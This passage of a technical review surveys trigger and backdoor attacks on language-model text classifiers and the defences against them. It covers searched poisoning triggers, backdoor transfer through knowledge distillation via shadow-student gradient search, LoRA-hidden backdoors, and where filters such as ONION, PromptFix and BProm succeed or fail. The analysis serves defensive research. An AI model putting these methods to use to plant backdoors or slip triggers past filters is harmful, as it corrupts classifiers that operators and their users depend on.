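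The searched word may also work without any poisoning. Qiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model tuned on clean data and tested with the searched word. That control matters most on Flan-T5, where poisoning 40 examples with a rare string did not work. On the larger Flan-T5, the trigger was meant to make the model answer "positive", yet accuracy on positive reviews fell from 98.0% to 80.6%. If the model had only learned to answer "positive" to the trigger, that accuracy should have risen, as it did on Llama 2. The word may partly be disrupting the model's classification, as an adversarial trigger would.

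One of their published examples raises the same doubt. They added the word "messages" to a question about films to make the model assign it to the subject "email", but a clean classifier might well associate that word with email.

An attacker may also search for a trigger because a word like "Options" looks less suspicious in a review than two random letters, or because a searched word might need fewer poisoned examples. Researchers could test the second reason by reducing the number of poisoned examples until an arbitrary string stops working, then checking whether a searched word still works.

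### From a large model to a small one

In knowledge distillation, an operator trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", usually to reduce computation. Schick and Schütze's full procedure is similar, with prompt-based models as the teachers. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a backdoor in the teacher can reach a student trained only on clean text.

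An ordinary planted trigger tends not to survive distillation, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights and has nothing to imitate if the trigger never appears in the training text. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for triggers among words that occur in texts with the attacker's target label but not in other texts. They discard words that point too obviously to the label, such as "good", and words whose vectors lie too close to those of texts with other labels.

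The attacker then simulates the distillation by training a "shadow" student on the teacher's outputs for clean text while training the poisoned teacher. The attacker uses the shadow student's gradients to find the trigger words that would affect a student most, then uses those words in the next round of poisoning the teacher. The search lengthens the trigger if it works too rarely on the shadow student, and shortens it to make it harder to notice if it works more often than necessary.

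Cheng and colleagues report that over 80% of the backdoor's effect transferred from the teacher to the student. The attacker controls the teacher but has no contact with the website's student, so the student counts as a closed model here. But Cheng and colleagues assume that the student has the same type of architecture as the teacher and that the website uses the dataset the attacker expects, which the attacker can encourage by publishing a clean dataset with the teacher.

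The choice of candidate words makes the 80% harder to interpret. If a word appears only in positive reviews, a student may learn to connect it with "positive" even from a clean teacher. The backdoor accounts only for the success beyond what a student with a clean teacher achieves.

### Adapters and newer models

Operators of large models now often share small add-ons instead of whole models. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two attacks that hide a backdoor in one kind of add-on, a LoRA module, including one that inserts the backdoor without training. The attacker's position is similar to that in *PPT*, because anyone who publishes an add-on for a particular public model can test the two together privately.

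Success rates from 2022 to 2024 may not hold for current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran representative attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Attacks that directly edit a model's weights were much less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones. A backdoor reported to transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in the 1-to-4-billion-parameter models they tested.

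Li and colleagues also describe triggers other than single rare words, including long text templates, recurring themes and cues that work across languages. An attacker who poisons data can choose any of these without searching a public model for a weakness.

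## What filters and training do to transferred triggers

Premise 4 was that the string reaches the closed model intact. The film website's operator can make this premise false by cleaning each review before the classifier reads it. The operator can also change the classifier so that the trigger stops working. Researchers have tested both defenses, but mostly against triggers planted in the defended model or made for it.

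### Deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter for planted triggers, which usually read badly in the text around them. The filter uses GPT-2 to calculate the text's perplexity, which for $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big)$$

The filter then leaves out one word at a time. A word's suspicion score is the perplexity of the full text minus the perplexity without that word, and the filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

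Suppose a review has nine ordinary words, each with a probability of 1 in 50, and one meaningless string with a probability of 1 in a million. Its perplexity is 135. Without the string it is 50, so the string scores 85. Without one of the ordinary words it is 150, so that word scores −16. (This assumes that a deletion doesn't change the other words' probabilities.)

In a review with 99 ordinary words, the same string would score only 5, so a threshold chosen on short reviews might miss it. A threshold of zero would catch it, but under the same assumption it would also delete every word that is less predictable than average. In real text, deleting a word that belongs there makes its neighbours harder to predict, which protects most ordinary words from deletion, but not all.

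Some ordinary words score as high as triggers. In one review that Qi and colleagues print, the planted string "tq" scored 211 and the name "Jagger" scored 86. In two others, a planted string scored 86.88 and the word "soccer" scored 86.90, so no threshold could delete that string and keep "soccer".

Even so, the filter lowered attack success by an average of 56 percentage points across three datasets and five kinds of planted trigger, and reduced accuracy by about one point. Qi and colleagues also examined 912 short film reviews containing a rare trigger word. The filter missed the trigger in 222 of them, and the attack succeeded every time. When it deleted the trigger, the success rate fell to 18%.

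The filter is weaker when the trigger is a whole sentence. On the same film reviews, it lowered a planted sentence's success rate on BERT only from 100% to 76%. According to *RAP* (2021), which proposes a different defence, a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, so the filter doesn't remove it.

Some newer backdoors don't depend on odd words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports tests of the ONION filter on backdoors in large language models. On news topics, two of the attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time after filtering, while a third succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

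### Filtering triggers from a public model

Xu and colleagues tried a simpler version of the filter on their own triggers. It deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity, so the operator doesn't need clean examples to choose a threshold. The triggers came from the public RoBERTa and the classifiers were tuned copies of it, so the test covers transfer only between models that share a base.

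On the SST film reviews, filtering reduced the ASR of the five-token position-specific triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 2.5 points. On hate speech, the ASR fell from 51.1% to 17.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 5 points. All four sets of found triggers had an ASR below 20% on both tasks after filtering. Without a filter, five random words had flipped 33.0% of the correct answers on SST, more than any set of filtered triggers did.

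The triggers planted with BToP did much better, at 79.7% on SST and 87.9% on hate speech. Xu and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be the more insidious threat. But the scoring favours BToP because it allows six triggers per text, about three of which should lead to the wrong label on a two-label task. The filter may still catch most single triggers. If it caught each of those three 59% of the time, independently, at least one would get through on about 80% of texts.

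Filtering probably also affects the two kinds of trigger differently. The filter either removes a planted token or leaves it intact. A found trigger of five tokens may lose much of its effect when the filter deletes one or two of them, though Xu and colleagues didn't test partial triggers.

No one seems to have tested the filter on triggers transferred from RoBERTa to BERT, Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. This gap matters less than it would for other defences, because the filter uses only the text and so would delete the same words from a review whichever model classified it. How the target model would classify the remaining text is still uncertain.

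Whether the filter is worth using depends on what share of reviews contain a trigger. If every wrong label does the website equal harm, the filter is worth using when it improves overall accuracy. With the 85.5% accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured on SST, it would do so only if more than about 6% of reviews contained one of the five-token triggers. This threshold would be higher if attackers got only one try per review, since the ASR allows three. A hate-speech filter might still be worth running at a much lower share, because people who add triggers to their posts are the ones it most needs to stop.

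### Natural triggers and a less favourable test

Xu and Wang tested their more natural triggers, some with a high original ASR and some with a low one, against a perplexity filter modelled on ONION. The table shows the ASR before and after filtering. The figures before filtering are calculated from the changes they report.

| Trigger | SST, before | SST, after | Hate speech, before | Hate speech, after |
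|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, original search | 52.2% | 27.8% | 79.1% | 50.1% |
| 3 tokens, natural, high ASR | 52.4% | 31.7% | 78.0% | 35.2% |
| 3 tokens, natural, low ASR | 30.0% | 25.8% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| 5 tokens, original search | 62.6% | 41.6% | 57.2% | 45.6% |
| 5 tokens, natural, high ASR | 99.8% | 46.1% | 73.0% | 45.1% |
| 5 tokens, natural, low ASR | 51.0% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 51.5% |
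| 7 tokens, original search | 87.9% | 39.2% | 74.7% | 43.0% |
| 7 tokens, natural, high ASR | 74.0% | 58.1% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| 7 tokens, natural, low ASR | 51.2% | 68.2% | 43.3% | 49.3% |

Averaged over the high and low groups, the natural triggers lost less than the original ones at every length on both tasks. Xu and Wang take this as evidence that natural triggers are more resilient. Part of the difference comes from including weak triggers, which can't drop as far because they start lower. The strong natural triggers lost more than the original ones in three of the six comparisons, including a loss of 54 points versus 21 at five tokens on SST.

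The filter also lowered accuracy far more than in the earlier test, by 9.8 points on SST and 15.9 on hate speech, and it protected less. The original five-token triggers started at 62.6% on SST in both tests, but the filter reduced that to 14.4% in the earlier test and only 41.6% in this one. Xu and Wang deleted words whose score passed "a certain threshold" but don't give its value. A higher threshold would explain the weaker protection, but it should also have deleted fewer ordinary words and so lowered accuracy less. The classifiers may be the cause, since they learned from only sixteen examples per label.

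These drawbacks make the filter hard to justify for a film website. If the classifier started from the same 85.5% accuracy, more than a third of reviews would have to contain the original five-token triggers for the filter to do more good than harm.

### When filtering raises the success rate

The attack success rate of the weak natural triggers went up after filtering in five of six comparisons (three lengths on two tasks). Xu and Wang treat this as a sign that the filter does not work against their method. It could also mean that the filter damaged the reviews so badly that the classifier would have got them wrong even without the trigger.

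The effect of filtering alone can be roughly estimated from the clean accuracies in Xu and colleagues' tests, 85.5% on SST and 81.8% on hate speech. Against those baselines, losses of 9.8 and 15.9 points mean that filtering makes at least 11% of the correct answers wrong on SST and 19% on hate speech. Xu and Wang don't say which texts they counted when measuring attack success. If they still counted all the texts that the classifier had got right before filtering, these errors would all count as successful attacks.

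On hate speech, damage looks like the better explanation. Before filtering, the nine sets of triggers ranged from 38% to 79%. Afterwards they ranged from 35% to 52%, and the weakest set had become the strongest. A result that depends so little on the trigger probably reflects the state of the classifier, which may have been giving most texts the same label.

On SST, by contrast, the seven-token natural triggers ended at 58% and 68%, well above the 39% of the original ones. The filter should harm a review's ordinary words to a similar degree whichever trigger the review contains, so this harm can't easily explain the gap. Longer natural triggers seem to survive the filter better, although the comparison rests on few strings. The filter might even make them more effective, if it deletes words from the review that reveal its sentiment and leaves the trigger in a shorter text.

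Running the filter on the same reviews without a trigger, and then with random words added, would show how much of each ASR comes from the filter. An operator can run both checks on a few hundred old reviews.

### Training the classifier on triggers

An operator who doesn't want to delete words can train the classifier to ignore triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the small 2026 project on grammatical triggers, the researchers searched for triggers that made a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive. They then put these triggers in front of training reviews, retrained the classifier and searched again. A hundred rounds took about two hours.

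They summarise the gain as a rise in accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, but the undefended classifier starts at 3% in their detailed results, so the gain is larger. The 12% matches the accuracy under their grammatical triggers in a separate experiment.

Training only on reviews with triggers gave the best result, and accuracy without a trigger rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. When the researchers also kept the original reviews in the training data, accuracy under attack reached only 33%, and accuracy without a trigger fell by about four points. Shorter runs of twenty rounds ended between 11% and 23%.

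These measurements cover only negative reviews. A classifier that had simply become more likely to answer "negative" would score better on them with or without a trigger, so its accuracy on positive reviews is needed to rule this out. Even the best version misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews.

The attacker in this experiment had the gradients of the classifier under attack, which an attacker of a closed model wouldn't have, so transferred triggers might do worse against a classifier trained this way. But they could exploit a weakness that the operator's own search never found, since Wallace and colleagues showed, by restarting their search, that one model can have many effective triggers. The project didn't try it, but an operator could search the public RoBERTa as the attacker does, add the resulting strings to the tuning data, and test the classifier on strings from a new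 search.

Training that doesn't use triggers can also help. Training on more labelled examples lowered the attack success rate of found triggers on prompt-based classifiers, and some preference-trained chat models resisted transferred suffixes.

### Cancelling a planted trigger

Retraining needs data, and a website with thirty-two reviews has little. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, leave the weights of a backdoored classifier alone and put a soft prompt in front of each input to cancel the backdoor. They train this prompt $p$ against a second set of vectors $t$ that imitates the unknown trigger:

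$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ w\, L\big(f(p \oplus x),\, y\big) \;-\; \min_{t}\, L\big(f(p \oplus t \oplus x),\, y'\big) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $y'$ is the label the attacker wants, and $w$ sets how much accuracy on clean text counts. The inner search looks for the imitation trigger that best produces $y'$ despite the current prompt. The outer search then changes the prompt so that even this trigger fails. Another term keeps the classifier's internal vector for clean text close to its original value. The operator doesn't need to know $y'$, because the method tries each label and picks the one with the strongest and most stable backdoor it finds.

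Zhang and colleagues tested PromptFix on 100 backdoored sentiment classifiers. With two training examples, it reduced the attack's average success rate from 91% to 16%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. An older method, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the model, reduced the success rate to 12%, but accuracy fell to 64%. With four examples, both methods reduced the success rate to about 11%, and accuracy was 75% with PromptFix and 71% with the older method.

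They also compared PromptFix with ONION on five kinds of backdoor in BERT, using film reviews. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Backdoor | Distinctive feature | No defence | ONION | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWP | Spread across the model's layers | 99.8% | 25.7% | 21.6% |
| EP | Confined to the trigger's embedding | 100% | 48.8% | 12.9% |
| NeuBA | Planted before the task is known | 60.8% | 21.2% | 10.3% |
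| TrojanLM | Trigger hidden in fluent generated text | 87.7% | 74.7% | 34.9% |
| SynBkd | Sentence structure as the trigger | 90.8% | 90.4% | 62.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report 55.9% for the last backdoor elsewhere in the same work. Either figure leaves the attacker with a good chance of success. PromptFix did even worse against SOS, whose trigger is several words that must all appear together. The attack still succeeded 72% of the time after the repair. When Zhang and colleagues masked ten tokens at a time in five copies of each text and combined the classifier's predictions by vote, the success rate fell to 31% with no loss of accuracy.

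The NeuBA result is most relevant to BToP, which descends from NeuBA. For BToP, Zhang and colleagues explain how an operator could train the repairing prompt during prompt tuning, when each trigger first becomes tied to a label, but they give no measurements.

All of these tests used triggers planted in the model being repaired. The inner search might also find weaknesses that nobody planted, since it looks for anything that pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. If so, PromptFix could give some protection against triggers from a public model, but this is untested. The method also needs gradients, so a website that rents a hosted model couldn't use it without the provider's help.

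### Checking a closed model for backdoors

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BProm, a test that a customer of a hosted model could use to check it for a backdoor. The test needs only queries and the probabilities the model returns, and it works on image classifiers.

The test gives the suspect model an unrelated task. It shrinks pictures from another dataset, surrounds them with a frame of adjustable noise, and tunes the frame until the model sorts the pictures as well as it can. A backdoor brings the attacker's chosen class next to all the others inside the model, because a trigger must be able to move any picture into that class. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes a backdoored model harder to adapt to the new task, so low accuracy on that task suggests a backdoor.

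To decide how low is suspicious, they train small clean and backdoored models, adapt them all in the same way, and train a detector on their outputs. About twenty models are enough. For two common backdoors in classifiers of small photographs, the detector ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. An older method needed 256 models and had a 92% to 96% chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one backdoored and one clean model.

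The defender needs a small clean sample of the kind of data the suspicious model learned from, and the test assumes a backdoor that sends every trigger to one class. A poisoned public model such as BToP fits that assumption poorly, because its triggers have no labels until somebody tunes it. Even a version that worked perfectly on text would leave the website exposed to adversarial triggers. Xu and colleagues found all of theirs on the public RoBERTa, which has no known backdoor and would presumably pass the test.
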